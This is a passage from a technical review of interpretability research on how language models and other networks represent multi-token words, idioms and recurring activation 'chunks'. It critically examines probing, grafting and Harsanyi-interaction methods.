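The procedure for reading out a model's vocabulary divided documents into non-overlapping sequences, choosing the highest-scoring ones first, and kept those that occurred more than once. The table shows how many of these were real multi-token words or names.

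| Model | On Wikipedia | On general text |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-2-7b | 44.9% | 29.7% |
| Llama-3-8b | 5% | 3% |

The Wikipedia list for Llama-2-7b had about 1,800 sequences. It included "North Dakota" and "Mediterranean", but also fragments like "enn State". It recovered only about 1.6% of the multi-token words and a similar share of the names. Many scores are averages over few cases, and nine of the ten highest-scoring sequences from the general text occurred just twice.

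Llama-3-8b has four times as many tokens in its vocabulary as Llama-2-7b, so more words reach it as single tokens. Feucht and colleagues suggest that its units are longer expressions, and the sequences recovered from it include "gold medalists" and "by per capita income". But we have no independent record of a model's units to check this against, and in one article the best-scoring sequence was the end of one sentence plus "After the Games she commented". Erasure is clear when averaged over thousands of words, but the score is much less reliable for deciding whether a given sequence is a unit.

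### Hard to read or gone?

A failed linear probe doesn't prove that the information is gone. The model could still encode it nonlinearly or in another place, as *Character Information in Language Models* (2026) cautions about its own probes.

*Language Models are Injective and Hence Invertible* (Nikolaou, Mencattini and colleagues, 2025) proves that different texts almost certainly give a transformer different activations, even at the last token alone. Billions of tests on six models found no exception. Some trace of "Star" must therefore remain at "Wars", but it could be too small for later layers to use. The paper also presents an algorithm that reconstructs the exact text, but it uses the activations at every position, as does the method in *Recovering Input Text from Hidden States* (2026). Its success therefore doesn't show how easily later layers could read "Star" from the activations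 at "Wars".

Tokens can still be recoverable when a single direction has replaced them, since a direction for "Star Wars" identifies both of its tokens. Similarly, models can often recover the letters inside a single token. In *Spelling-out is not Straightforward* (2025), probes on the input vectors of three models identified a token's first letter more than 80% of the time but did worse on each later letter. The models could often spell the words anyway, apparently by retrieving the letters in higher layers.

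A more serious rival explanation is that the model moves the tokens to new directions once a word is complete. Ordinary probes would then fail even though the code was still additive. One could test this by training a probe only on the last tokens of some words and names, then trying it on others. If a probe trained on "Star Wars" and other names could detect "Star" in "Star Trek", the token would still have an accessible direction of its own.

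### The whole word as a single input

To replace a word's tokens with a single unit, a network must represent the whole word as well as lose information about the separate tokens. Kaplan, Oren and colleagues (2024) looked for this whole-word representation in *From Tokens to Words*. They first compared 10,000 real words with nonwords made by shuffling the words' tokens, keeping endings such as "ing" at the end. Using the last token's activation in Llama-2-7b, a simple classifier distinguished words from nonwords with up to 89% accuracy, against 50% for guessing. Accuracy was only 61% at the second-to-last token, where the word is still incomplete. The model therefore represents more than the fact that some tokens often occur together.

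They then took words with their own token, such as "cats", and split them artificially into pieces such as "ca" and "ts". A version of the logit lens showed which token in the model's vocabulary was closest to the activation at the last piece. From about layer 8, this was usually the original word, and the share of such cases peaked at more than 80% around layer 15. For misspelled words, the closest token was the correctly spelled word in about 40% of cases at best, also around layer 15. Because the unit can tolerate a wrong letter, it can't simply be a record of the exact tokens.

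Words that really are spread over several tokens have no entry in the model's vocabulary to compare with. Kaplan and colleagues therefore took the activation at the word's last token and inserted it, as if it were a single input token, into a prompt asking the model to repeat a word twice. With activations from layers 5 to 7, the model wrote out the full word in 64% of cases, although it had never received such a vector as an input. This worked with activations from at least one layer for 77.4% of words.

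The model can regenerate the tokens from layers where linear probes already do badly, which answers much of the question about whether the tokens are lost. This also suggests that the fused vector works as one item. However, a vector that held the tokens separately might also pass the repetition test, so comparing the fused vector with an explicitly additive one is more informative.

Kaplan and colleagues added words to a model's vocabulary, giving each new word either its fused vector, mapped into the space of input tokens, or the average of its tokens' vectors. Both versions then received the same short training, with the rest of the model frozen. On English Wikipedia, the model correctly produced the new words 17.1% of the time with fused vectors and 7.1% with averages. On Arabic Wikipedia, the figures were 40.2% and 11.7%. The average is a crude additive code because it discards the order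 of the tokens, but it is clearly a poor substitute for the word.

### How the model assembles the word

Kaplan and colleagues propose that attention first gathers the pieces at the last token, and that the *feedforward layers*, which process each position separately, then retrieve the word from memory. When they removed the few feedforward outputs that resembled the whole word, recognition of split words such as "eating" ("eat" and "ing") fell from 85% to 18%. Removing the same number at random had little effect. The comparison is slightly circular, because they chose the outputs with the same lens they used to measure success. A test on country names avoids this problem. The model named the capital correctly 88% of the time when the country's name was split in two. Accuracy fell to 74% when they removed random outputs, and to 41% when they removed the outputs for the country's name.

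In *Inside the LLM Word Factory*, Busigin and Pinter (2026) give a more detailed causal account. They split single-token words and measured how similar the late activation at the last piece was to that of the intact word. Some splits came close to the intact word, such as "poor" split into "po" and "or" (0.91), while others did not, such as "error" split into "err" and "or" (0.48). Both splits end in "or", so the feedforward layers can treat them differently only if attention brings in information from the first piece.

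They copied the output of attention at layer 1 (the second layer) from successful runs into failed ones, which closed 53% of the gap to the successful word on average. In ordinary two-word sequences, such as "the cat" and "a cat", a comparable swap closed only about 6%. When two words shared their first piece instead, copying the attention output closed almost none of the gap, while copying the feedforward output closed 53%. So attention brings a signal that depends mainly on the first piece, and the feedforward layer combines it with the second. Busigin and Pinter found the same roles for attention and feedforward layers in twelve models.

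They also argue against retrieval from a stored list. Multiplying the feedforward output by a factor between 0 and 1 improved the word smoothly, with no sudden step. I don't find this convincing, because the scaling happens after any retrieval, so we would expect a smooth response from a retrieved vector too. Varying the layer's input would be a better test. Their method also covers only words that exist as single tokens, so we can't use it to test whether "northeastern" forms in the same way.

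### Copying words and copying tokens

In *The Dual-Route Model of Induction*, Feucht, Todd and colleagues (2025) studied *induction heads*, attention heads that help a model repeat something from earlier in its text. Known induction heads copy one token at a time. Feucht and colleagues found others, later in the model, that copy the whole assembled word.

To find the word-copying heads, the researchers had a model repeat a sequence ending in a multi-token word, such as "waxwing", split into "w", "ax" and "wing". They took each head's output just before the repeated "w" and inserted it at the same position in a prompt whose earlier text was random. If this made "ax" more likely one step later, after "w", the head was probably carrying information about more than the next token. The word-copying heads also usually attended to the ends of words. When the next word to copy was "windowpane", they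 attended to "ane", while the token-copying heads attended to "window".

Ablation separated the two groups in Llama-2-7b:

| Task | Without word-copying heads | Without token-copying heads |
|---|---|---|
| Translating words, giving synonyms or antonyms | Much worse | Still works |
| Copying random tokens | Still works | Fails |
| Copying English words | Still works | Still works |

The model can still copy English words after either ablation because it can use the other route. With 32 token-copying heads removed, Llama-2-7b began to paraphrase sentences it was supposed to repeat, changing "comments to his lines" to "comments on his lines". Llama-3-8b and OLMo-2-7b gave similar results, but removing token-copying heads had a less clear effect in Pythia.

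This is good evidence for the third criterion, that the network uses the unit as one item. It also shows that erasure at the last token doesn't remove the parts from the network. The token-copying heads can still read the earlier tokens at their own positions.

The word-copying heads carry something closer to a meaning than to a particular sequence of tokens. When Feucht and colleagues moved these heads' outputs from a Spanish–Italian translation of "child" into a Japanese–Chinese prompt, the model produced the Chinese word for "child". Many token sequences lead to that meaning, just as many pairs of digits lead to a sum ending in 5. But the model also recovered the exact word in Kaplan and colleagues' repetition test, so the word's form must survive too. Feucht, Wallace and Bau (2025), in *Vector Arithmetic in Concept and Token Subspaces*, used the two kinds of head to find separate parts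 of the activation for meaning and for form. Arithmetic such as Athens − Greece + China = Beijing gave the right answer 80% of the time in the part for meaning, compared with 47% in the raw activation. The part for form supported sums such as coding − code + dance = dancing.

### Idioms and fixed phrases

The tokens in "northeastern" have no useful meaning individually, so a model loses little by discarding information about them. Idioms are harder because their words also have literal meanings, which may be the intended ones.

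Gomes (2025), in *Anatomy of an Idiom*, compared "That was a piece of cake" with "That was easy" inside Gemma 2-2B. By layer 4, the model's representations of the two sentences had a cosine similarity of about 0.6. Variants such as "a slice of cake" stayed below about 0.45, although their literal meaning is almost the same as the idiom's. The figurative meaning therefore depends on the familiar combination of words. Some attention heads contributed to many idioms, but each idiom used its own direction in those heads, so Gomes found no general signal that marks a phrase as an idiom.

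An idiom's literal meaning persists alongside its figurative one. *Tug-of-war between idioms' figurative and literal interpretations in LLMs* (Oh, Huang and colleagues, 2025) tested Llama-3.2-1B on 245 idioms in sentences such as "He would kick the bucket because he was so". The continuation "old" fits the figurative reading, and "angry" fits the literal one. Neutralising the attention output at layer 1 on the idiom's tokens lowered the total probability of figurative continuations by 0.30 and raised that of literal ones by 0.16. Early layers thus promote the figurative reading and suppress the literal one. The paper also traces a separate route that carries the literal reading to the output. In the terms used earlier, this is a conjunctive unit that partly cancels its parts.

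Phrases such as "pick up" let researchers compare common and rare combinations, a comparison missing from Houghton and colleagues' study of words in grammatical classes. In *The Holistic Storage of Verb+Up Phrases in Text-based and Audio-based Language Models* (2026), the activation for "up" in a phrase was less similar to the activation for "up" on its own when the phrase was frequent or predictable. The difference grew gradually from layer to layer, without a sharp switch from a sum of the words to a single unit. It appeared even in models trained on about as much language as a person encounters.

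I think this is good evidence that familiarity changes how a model represents a part. It is weaker evidence that the model represents the whole phrase as a unit, since the representation of "up" could change because the model is predicting different next words after a common phrase. Inserting the activation from "pick up" as a single input, as Kaplan and colleagues did with words, would help distinguish these two explanations.

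### From words to other combinations

Words are about the most favourable case for chunks that a network is likely to encounter. They are frequent, their pieces also occur in other words, and the right response to the whole word often has little to do with the pieces. In theory, a separate unit is useful under these conditions. Where the parts keep their meaning, as in idioms and phrases with "up", the whole only partly replaces them. The results on words give little reason to expect a unit for a phrase like "yellow shovel", which can be interpreted from its parts.

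Tokens also come in order, so the model can collect information from earlier tokens at a word's last token, and only one word can end there. A chess position has no equivalent square and may contain several familiar groups at once, so a network such as Leela would have to form a chunk elsewhere, perhaps at one of the group's squares or across all of them.

An experimenter could adapt Feucht and colleagues' 2024 method to test whether a chess network has a single unit for a group of pieces. They would train probes to read the neighbouring pieces from the activation at a castled king's square, then check whether accuracy falls more for common pawn arrangements than for rare ones. A larger fall for common arrangements would suggest that the network replaces the individual pieces with a unit for the group. If there were no such difference, the network might still add a unit for the group while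 keeping the individual pieces.

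## Recurring activity patterns treated as chunks

Few studies of combinations in neural networks use the word "chunk", but *Concept-Guided Interpretability via Neural Chunking* (Wu, Alaniz and colleagues, 2025) borrows it from the psychology of memory. People make sense of large amounts of sensory data by noticing recurring patterns, and Wu and colleagues propose interpreting a network's activations the same way. Their *reflection hypothesis* is that the activity of a well-trained network mirrors the regularities in its training data. For example, if "cheese" keeps appearing in the text, some pattern of activity should keep appearing in the network. They first set this out a few months earlier in *Discovering Chunks in Neural Embeddings for Interpretability* (2025).

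### A chunk as a region of activity

Wu and colleagues define a chunk by a set of neurons C, an average pattern m over those neurons, and a distance Δ. An activation h belongs to the chunk if

‖h_C − m_C‖² / d ≤ Δ

where h_C is the part of the activation in C and d is the number of neurons in the layer. A chunk is therefore a ball around an average pattern that the network often revisits. Neurons outside C can have any value.

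This definition is much broader than the one used so far. It doesn't require cues, so the pattern for a single token can be a chunk, and it also applies to combinations in a purely additive code. Suppose a layer has only two neurons, and cue A sets one to 1 while cue B sets the other to 1. The average pattern for the pair is (1, 1). The patterns for A alone, (1, 0), and B alone, (0, 1), are each at a squared distance of 1 from it, or 0.5 after dividing by d = 2. With Δ at 0.1, the ball contains the pair and excludes each cue alone, although the network has no unit for the pair. The conjunction comes from testing whether a pattern is inside the ball, much as it can come from a sparse autoencoder's encoder.

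### Sequences in small recurrent networks

The first experiments used *recurrent networks*, which read a sequence one symbol at a time and carry a hidden state from each step to the next. Wu and colleagues trained networks with 12 hidden neurons to predict the next letter. In one sequence ABCD repeated, in another it appeared occasionally among E's, and in a third among random E's, F's and G's. In all three, the hidden state went through a recognisable pattern whenever ABCD occurred.

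To extract such patterns, they used *discrete sequence chunking*:

1. Sort the values of each neuron into a few clusters and number the clusters.
2. Replace each hidden state with the list of its neurons' cluster numbers. In one network the state for A became 221103343111.
3. Find the states that most often follow one another and merge each frequent pair into a new dictionary entry.
4. Divide the sequence up again using the larger dictionary, and repeat until nothing more merges.

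Tokenizers build their lists of word fragments in much the same way. In the network that produced the string above, A, B, C and D each corresponded to one string, while E corresponded to at least a dozen. Wu and colleagues suggest that the network creates extra states to distinguish occurrences of E in different contexts. A lookup table from strings to letters identified the current letter perfectly on new sequences.

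These networks cannot have a conjunctive unit in their hidden state, because they have no ReLU or other nonlinear step there. As Wu and colleagues specify them, each new state is a weighted sum of the current letter and the previous state, plus a constant. If x₀ is the current letter, x₁ the one before it, and so on, the state works out as

h = Ux₀ + VUx₁ + V²Ux₂ + … + constant

where U and V are tables of weights. The cues here are facts such as "the letter two steps ago was B", and the state is the sum of their vectors. The interaction term is always zero. ABCD still produces a recurring pattern, because the same letters in the same order always add the same vectors. The many strings for E need no special explanation either, since the state after an E contains fading traces of whatever came before it.

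Training changed the patterns. Wu and colleagues compared trained and untrained networks on sequences of the words CDAB, AB and ABCD among E's, where the letter after CD depends on what came before. The trained networks had more distinct states and a larger dictionary, and covering a sequence took about as many chunks as it had words. The untrained networks' activity was, if anything, more regular, so recurring patterns don't show that a network has learned anything, although their variety may. Wu and colleagues caution that the larger dictionary could partly come from using too many clusters.

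They also trained networks on vocabularies in which longer words contained shorter ones. With deeper nesting, the method found more chunks, and each could cover a longer stretch of activity. The hypothesis predicts this result, but an additive memory would also produce it, because longer repeated words leave longer repeated sequences of states.

### Transplanting a hidden state

Wu and colleagues then used *grafting*, which replaces a network's hidden state with one recorded elsewhere, to test whether the patterns affect predictions. One network had just received A after an E and was predicting B. When they inserted the state for A and gave the network B as input, it predicted C. With the state for B and the input C, it predicted D, and with the state for C and the input D, it predicted E.

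This demonstration changed the state and the input together. In a sequence where ABCD appears among E's, B is always followed by C, and D is always followed by E, so the new input alone might have produced the result. Changing only the state while keeping the input fixed would separate their effects.

A second experiment comes closer to that. Two identical networks learned the words ABCD, GHI and JKLMN, and then had to learn ABCDLMN, which joins ABCD to the end of JKLMN. Whenever one of the networks read D, the researchers replaced its state with the state for K after J. That state normally leads to L, so the network predicted L after D instead of E. During learning, it predicted the new sequence more accurately than the network they left alone.

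The graft shows that a state learned in one word can be useful in another. But it also gives the network the one answer that the new word requires, since L, M and N already followed one another in JKLMN, so some of the higher accuracy comes from the graft. To measure what the network learned, we would have to stop grafting and then test both networks. The experiment would also work if the state were additive, because the next prediction depends on the hidden state vector, however the network arrived at it.

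### Chunks that extend over time

An entry for ABCD covers twelve neurons over four steps. Wu and colleagues call such entries "spatial-temporal" chunks in slides for the conference version of the paper. By contrast, researchers usually apply analysis of variance, probes and sparse autoencoders to one activation at a time, so they could easily miss a combination that exists only as a fixed sequence of states.

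A fixed sequence of activity patterns fits the definition of a chunk as a collection of strongly associated elements, but it does not show that the network has anything like Chase and Simon's label for the whole. Better evidence for such a label would be a component of the network's state that appears when ABCD begins, lasts until it ends, and is absent when the same letters come in another order.

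The language-model experiments capture little of this dimension because their methods match single activations. Wu and colleagues leave capturing multi-token chunks without labels to future work.

### Detecting "cheesecake" in a language model

Clustering every neuron separately is impractical in a large network, so for Llama-3-8b, a language model from 2024, Wu and colleagues used *population averaging*. It requires text with known occurrences of a word:

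1. Record the activation at the last token of each occurrence and average these activations.
2. Keep only the neurons whose value stays within a set tolerance of the average at every occurrence. With a tolerance of 0.2, a neuron with values 0.9, 1.0 and 1.1 stays in, and one with values −2, 0 and 2 does not.
3. Set Δ to the largest distance, over the remaining neurons, between any of these activations and the average.
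4. In new text, report the word wherever the activation is within Δ of the average.

They tried 40 tolerances, from 2 down to about 0.0003, and chose the one that best separated the word from other words in the training text. Δ is the largest distance in that text, so every training occurrence passes automatically and the choice of tolerance can only reduce false alarms.

The rule selects neurons that are consistent, even if they aren't selective. A neuron whose value is 0.1 for every word would be selected for "cheese", "cake" and "people". Including it does little harm to detection, but a neuron's membership in C doesn't show that it represents the word.

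The patterns for "cheese", "cake" and "cheesecake" identified their words in a new passage with few errors at every layer, and each was distinct from the other two. Patterns from earlier layers worked better. Wu and colleagues think this is because later layers distinguish more contexts, which would also explain why averaging worked less well for prepositions than for words with specific meanings. They got similar results for the 100 most common English words, and in three smaller models with quite different designs.

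This test is easier to pass than it may seem. Detection is usually perfect in the input layer because, as Wu and colleagues point out, each token has a fixed vector there. If "cheesecake" is a single token, the model receives a different vector for it than for "cheese" or "cake" before it computes anything. If the word is split, its last piece is still a different token from the separate word "cake", because it usually lacks the initial space. Good detection in later layers shows that this difference survives, but it could also survive in an additive code.

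The evidence also comes from a narrow range of text. The training passage is one long paragraph about cheesecake that contains that word roughly 20 times, and the test passage is another paragraph on the same subject. We can't tell from these passages how often the detector would give false alarms in ordinary text.

### Is the comparison with sparse autoencoders fair?

Wu and colleagues compared their population-averaging detector with a ready-made sparse autoencoder for Llama-3. For the autoencoder, they selected the latents most active for each word and used the training passage to set an activation threshold. Overall, population averaging detected the words better.

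The comparison favours population averaging, mainly because of how the two methods are trained. Both read the whole activation, a latent doing so through its row of encoder weights. But population averaging fits an entire pattern to labelled examples of "cheese", whereas the autoencoder learned its directions from general text, and the labels only help to select a latent and set one threshold. If the autoencoder has separate latents for cheese as an ingredient and for "Cheese" at the start of a sentence, neither will find every occurrence.

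A linear probe trained on the same passage would be a fairer comparison, since it also uses labels and the full activation. Another option is to apply population averaging to the autoencoder's latents instead of the network's neurons, so that the result would depend on the two sets of units rather than on which method used labels.

A more accurate detector of "cheesecake" isn't better evidence for a chunk, because it may combine thousands of separate signals. A single latent that detected "cheesecake" almost as well would be better evidence, unless it too merely combined those signals.

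### A pattern for a type of story

Wu and colleagues also applied population averaging to a more abstract combination, a sequence of events in which someone goes to a place that sells food, buys something, eats it and reacts. In one story, a person buys a muffin at a bakery, walks to a park, takes a bite and smiles. They trained the detector on activations from the end of the sentence, using 20 stories of this type and 13 others, then tested it on 18 new stories of this type and 15 others. The pattern appeared in the stories that followed the sequence and not in the rest.

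If the network does represent the sequence as a whole, the sequence would be a chunk that no list of tokens could define. But the control stories lack some of the events. In one, a person microwaves leftovers, eats them on the couch and looks at a phone, without buying anything. A detector that responded only to buying food would therefore do well at telling the stories apart, as would one that added up the four events and applied a threshold. Better controls would contain all four events in the wrong order, or any three of them in the right order.

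The sample is also small. Even with no false alarms in 15 control stories, the true false-alarm rate could be as high as about 18% (the upper end of a one-sided 95% interval).

### Changing what the model writes

To test whether Llama-3-8b uses these patterns, Wu and colleagues grafted them into its activations by setting the neurons in C to their average values for "cheese", "cake" or "cheesecake" at one token of a prompt. They then let the model continue. Asked how it was doing, the unaltered model described itself as a young law student who loved art. With the pattern for "cake", it wrote about cakes. In their slides, they present a test of grafting with a sample size of 100 and call the method effective for many concepts and types of question.

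They also did the reverse, setting the neurons in C to zero on prompts designed to elicit the word. This could stop the model from producing it.

In a summary for general readers, Wu and colleagues take the grafting results as evidence that chunks causally influence the computation. The results support this for chunks as they define them, but do not show that the model uses a combination as one item, the third criterion for a chunk in the stricter sense. If the pattern for "cheesecake" were only the sum of a cheese vector and a cake vector, grafting it would add both cues, and the model would probably still write about cheesecake.

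Setting neurons to zero is even harder to interpret, because those neurons also carry other information, and some may have a steady value that the rest of the network relies on. The experiment needs a control that zeroes the same number of neurons chosen for an unrelated word. If the control also stopped the model from writing "cheese", the original result would be weak evidence that the first set of neurons represents cheese.

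### Finding patterns without labels

The third method, *unsupervised chunk discovery*, does not need to know which words to look for. It learns a dictionary of K patterns, D₁ to D_K, from M activations, X₁ to X_M, by minimising

L = −(1/M) Σₘ maxₖ cos(Dₖ, Xₘ)

For each activation, training finds the dictionary pattern with the highest cosine similarity and increases that similarity. Cosine similarity depends only on direction, not length. Wu and colleagues used 2,000 patterns for each layer of Llama-3-8b and trained them on the model's activations on Jane Austen's *Emma*.

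The method describes each activation with one pattern, whereas a sparse autoencoder adds up several, so the method is more biased towards combinations. In the earlier example of the red triangle, a pattern for "red" has a cosine of 0.71 with the sum of the "red" and "triangle" vectors, while a pattern for "red triangle" has a cosine of 1. A dictionary of 2,000 patterns has room for all 100 combinations of ten colours and ten shapes, so training would favour learning them.

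In layer 10, the cosine between an activation and its best-matching pattern was typically around 0.5, so a single pattern accounted for only about a quarter of the activation's squared length.

Commas tended to share patterns in early layers, as did adjectives, but both groups split up in later layers. Wu and colleagues also looked for the pattern that correlated best with each part of speech, and some matches, such as the one for possessive nouns, were very close. This is good evidence that the method finds recurring structure without labels, but a part of speech is a property that many different words share, not a combination of particular cues.

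### The missing comparison with a sum

Neither of the two papers compares the pattern for "cheesecake" with the sum of the patterns for "cheese" and "cake". That comparison would be a natural way to test whether a recurring pattern is more than the sum of its parts.

Wu and colleagues found that a word has a different pattern when it is the latest word than when the model has already moved past it. An additive code for "cheesecake" would therefore combine the pattern for "cake" as the latest word with the pattern for "cheese" as the word just before it, rather than the patterns each word has when it is the latest.

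A set of four phrases takes care of this, if we measure every activation at the second word:

interaction = cheese cake − cheese lamp − pencil cake + pencil lamp

Writing "cheese cake" as two words keeps it comparable with the other phrases. An experimenter would use many words in place of "pencil" and "lamp", put the phrases in the same sentences, and estimate the interaction from two separate halves of the data, as Houghton and colleagues did. Checking whether the sum falls inside the "cheesecake" ball would be too lenient, because the least typical training example sets the ball's radius.

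| Result | What it would mean |
|---|---|
| The interaction is close to zero | An additive code explains the recurring pattern |
| The interaction lies only along the directions of the cues | Rescaling may explain it |
| There is a new direction, and both cues are as readable as before | The network may add a conjunctive unit |
| There is a new direction, and probes trained on other phrases no longer find the cues | The network may replace the parts with a unit |

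Grafting could then test whether the model uses the difference between the measured pattern for "cheese cake" and the additive prediction. The experimenter would insert the two patterns in separate runs. If both made the model write about cheesecake equally often, the difference would matter little for this behaviour. If only the measured pattern did, and the additive prediction led to text about cheese and about cakes separately, the model would be using something specific to the combination.

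Results on multi-token words give some reason to expect a difference. Kaplan and colleagues found that a word's fused vector worked much better as a new vocabulary entry than the average of its tokens' vectors. But "cheese cake" also has a meaning that "pencil cake" lacks, so an interaction between its words could reflect meaning as well as familiarity. Repeating the comparison with common and rare phrases whose meanings are equally easy to work out from their parts would help separate the effects of meaning and familiarity.

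## Tests from inputs and outputs alone

Most of the tests so far need access to a network's activations, which outsiders don't have for many commercial models. But anyone who can change the inputs and see the outputs can check whether the response to two cues together is the sum of the responses to each alone. Psychologists have long run this kind of test on animals by measuring only their behaviour.

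### Elements and configurations in animal learning

Suppose a rat hears a tone (A) while a light flashes (B), and then gets food. It might learn about the tone and the light separately, or about the pair as one configuration.

Rescorla and Wagner's model of learning is an example of the first view. As *Accounting for individual differences in human associative learning* describes it, each cue has its own associative strength, and the strength of a compound is the sum of its cues' strengths, V(AB) = V(A) + V(B). After each trial, the strength of each cue that was present changes in proportion to the difference between the actual outcome and this sum.

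People and animals can learn *negative patterning*, but a model that only adds the strengths of the cues cannot. In this task, which is like exclusive-or, the animal gets food after A alone and after B alone, but not after A and B together. If the correct responses are 1, 1 and 0, the closest additive solution gives each cue a strength of 1/3. The model then predicts a response of 2/3 to the pair, so its strongest response is to the one stimulus that is never followed by food.

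One fix is to add another cue that is present only when A and B occur together. If its strength is −2, the total for the pair is 1 + 1 − 2 = 0. In network terms, this is the additive code plus a conjunctive unit.

John Pearce's configural theory (1987) is closer to replacement. *Super and deepened-extinction in human predictive learning* explains that, in this theory, each pattern of cues forms a configuration, and only configurations become associated with outcomes. The response to a pattern is the sum of the strengths of all known configurations, each weighted by its similarity to that pattern. If A and B are equally salient, the similarity of A to AB is 1/2 and that of A to B is zero. Strengths of 2 for A, 2 for B and −2 for AB then solve the task, because the response is 2 − 1 = 1 to A or B alone and −2 + 1 + 1 = 0 to AB.

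Both theories predict that negative patterning can be learned, so success at the task doesn't decide between them, but a version with three cues can. In that version, single cues and pairs predict the outcome, but all three cues together do not. If the cues are equally salient and nothing else matters, Pearce's similarity rule puts the response to a pair exactly halfway between the responses to a single cue and to all three, so pairs should get weaker responses than single cues. *Indicators of Early and Late Processing Reveal the Importance of Within-Trial-Time* reports an experiment in which people predicted a medical symptom and responded slightly more strongly to pairs than to single cues. This suggests that the effects of the separate cues still add up to some extent, even in people who have learned the exception.

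### From two cues to many

Let v be the output for a given set of cues. The interaction between two cues is the quantity that Litman measured for chess forks:

interaction = v(AB) − v(A) − v(B) + v(none)

For negative patterning it is 0 − 1 − 1 + 0 = −2, the strength of the extra cue in the first repair. The last term, the response when neither cue is present, is needed to rule out plain addition. If the background had a strength of 2 and each cue a strength of −1, addition would correctly give 1 for each cue alone and 0 for both together. It fails only because it also predicts a response of 2 when neither cue is present.

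The *Harsanyi dividend* extends the formula to any set of cues S. It comes from game theory, where John Harsanyi used it to find what a group of players achieves beyond what its smaller groups achieve. In the notation used here,

I(S) = Σ (−1)^(|S| − |T|) v(T)

where the sum covers every subset T of S, including the empty one, and |S| is the number of cues in S. For three cues this is

I(ABC) = v(ABC) − v(AB) − v(AC) − v(BC) + v(A) + v(B) + v(C) − v(none)

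In the three-cue version of negative patterning, I(ABC) is 0 − 3 + 3 − 0 = 0. Each single cue contributes 1 and each pair contributes −1, so the total for all three cues is zero without a three-way term. The output may therefore contain no three-way interaction even when only the full set of three requires a different response.

### The claim that networks encode a few interactions

Quanshi Zhang and his colleagues have used this formula to argue that trained networks encode a small number of symbolic combinations. *Does a Neural Network Really Encode Symbolic Concepts?* (Li and Zhang, 2023) gives the example of "green hand", meaning a beginner. If a network has learned the phrase, the two words together should have an effect that disappears when either is missing.

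The researchers remove a cue by masking it, which means replacing it with a baseline value. For a table of measurements, the baseline is the average of each measurement. For a word in a language model, it is a fixed vector intended to carry no information. With ten cues, each input has 1,024 masked versions, and the researchers run the network on all of them. The output is usually the log-odds of the correct answer, log(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability the network assigns to that answer.

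Ren, Gao and colleagues (2023), in *Where We Have Arrived in Proving the Emergence of Sparse Interaction Primitives*, applied this to the language models OPT-1.3B, LLaMA-7B and Aquila-7B. They chose ten words in each of 1,000 sentences and counted an interaction as salient if it was larger than 5% of the largest one in that sentence. On average, about 30 to 50 of the 1,024 possible interactions were salient.

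They also prove that interactions are sparse if three conditions hold: very large sets of cues have no interaction, the average output does not fall as more cues become visible, and the average output is not too low when many cues are hidden. The second condition held for 84.5% to 89.9% of the sentences, depending on the model.

More recent language models gave similar results. Zhang, Ren and Lou (2026), in *Mathematical Principles and Experimental Discoveries of the Emergence of Symbolic Patterns*, included models with up to 14 billion parameters and networks for images and three-dimensional shapes. They used AND interactions, which take effect only when all their cues are visible, and OR interactions, which take effect when at least one is. The average number of salient interactions per input ranged from 10.2 to 79.1 across the models. The 100 largest interactions reproduced the outputs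 for all masked versions almost perfectly (R² of 0.997, where 1 is perfect).

Many interactions also recurred from one input to another. In a network that detects glasses in photographs, the cues were nine parts of the face, such as the nose and the left eye. A list of 100 interactions covered 83.0% of the salient ones in a typical photograph. For motorbikes, also with nine parts, the figure was 68.7%.

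### Objections to the claim

Li and Zhang themselves raise the most basic objection, that the dividends might be only a mathematical transformation. The dividends of all subsets add up to the output whatever the network does, and they would do so even if the outputs were 1,024 random numbers. The evidence for the claim therefore has to come from sparsity and transfer.

The sparsity shows that the 1,024 numbers are related, because 100 terms could not otherwise reproduce them so well. But the counts include single cues as interactions of order one. A purely additive network with ten cues would have up to ten "interactions", close to the lowest average that Zhang and colleagues found. Ten cues also form 45 pairs, so a network with only single effects and pairs could have 55.

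The extraction method also favours sparsity. There are about twice as many possible AND and OR interactions as outputs, so many solutions fit. Zhang and colleagues choose the one whose interactions have the smallest total size while reproducing every output to within a small tolerance. *Defining and Extracting generalizable interaction primitives from DNNs* (2024) found that a modified extraction gave sparser interactions than the original formula, and that different networks shared more of them.

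An OR relation shows why the choice matters. If the output is 1 whenever at least one of three patches is blue, the Harsanyi formula gives 1 for each patch, −1 for each pair and 1 for the three together. It splits one rule into seven interactions, and with ten patches it would produce 1,023.

The results also depend on the baseline, the value that replaces a masked input. If the output is the product of two inputs, both equal to 1, the interaction is 1 with a baseline of 0 but 1 − 0.5 − 0.5 + 0.25 = 0.25 with a baseline of 0.5. Masking may also produce inputs unlike anything in training, such as a sentence with several blank words, and the network may be responding to that unfamiliarity. Games partly avoid this problem. *Explaining How a Neural Network Play the Go Game* (2023) masks a stone by removing it from the board, which still leaves an arrangement of stones.

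Transfer between networks is weaker evidence than it seems. Li and Zhang found that roughly 50% to 95% of one network's salient interactions were also salient in another network trained on the same task, with the strongest interactions shared most often. For the same number of randomly chosen sets of cues, the overlap was usually below 5%. But salient interactions in real networks tend to involve small sets of cues, and random choices rarely do, so the control should also match the sizes of the sets. Because the formula uses only outputs, two networks with the same outputs have the same interactions, however different they are inside.

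Zhang and colleagues trained two copies of an image network on separate halves of a dataset. The copies shared less of the effect of larger combinations, from over 70% for single cues to only about a third for six-cue interactions. Interactions among many cues also grew as the network began to overfit. This doesn't count against chunks, since chunks depend on experience, and two networks trained on different data might learn different ones.

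### Searching long inputs

Testing every subset is impossible for long texts, since 100 words have more than 10³⁰ subsets. *SPEX* (Kang, Butler and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that can handle about 1,000 inputs if only a few interactions matter. In "Her acting never fails to impress", methods that score each word separately give positive scores to "never" and "fails", while SPEX identifies the combination of the two.

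SPEX uses a Fourier transform rather than Harsanyi dividends. The Harsanyi dividend for "never" and "fails" is their interaction when every other word is masked. The Fourier coefficient for the pair is a quarter of their interaction averaged over all ways of masking the other words.

This averaging reduces noise. If each output has independent noise with a standard deviation of 1, the Harsanyi interaction between two of ten words has a standard deviation of 2, and averaging over all 1,024 masked versions reduces that to 1/8. The Harsanyi interaction among all ten words has a standard deviation of 32. Kang and colleagues report that an earlier algorithm based on the Harsanyi form failed in practice because it amplified noise.

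SPEX finds the important coefficients by taking its masks from an error-correcting code, a scheme for recovering a message from a noisy signal. The masks group many coefficients into a few sums. If only one coefficient in a sum is large, changing the masks flips that coefficient's sign in a pattern that identifies the words involved.

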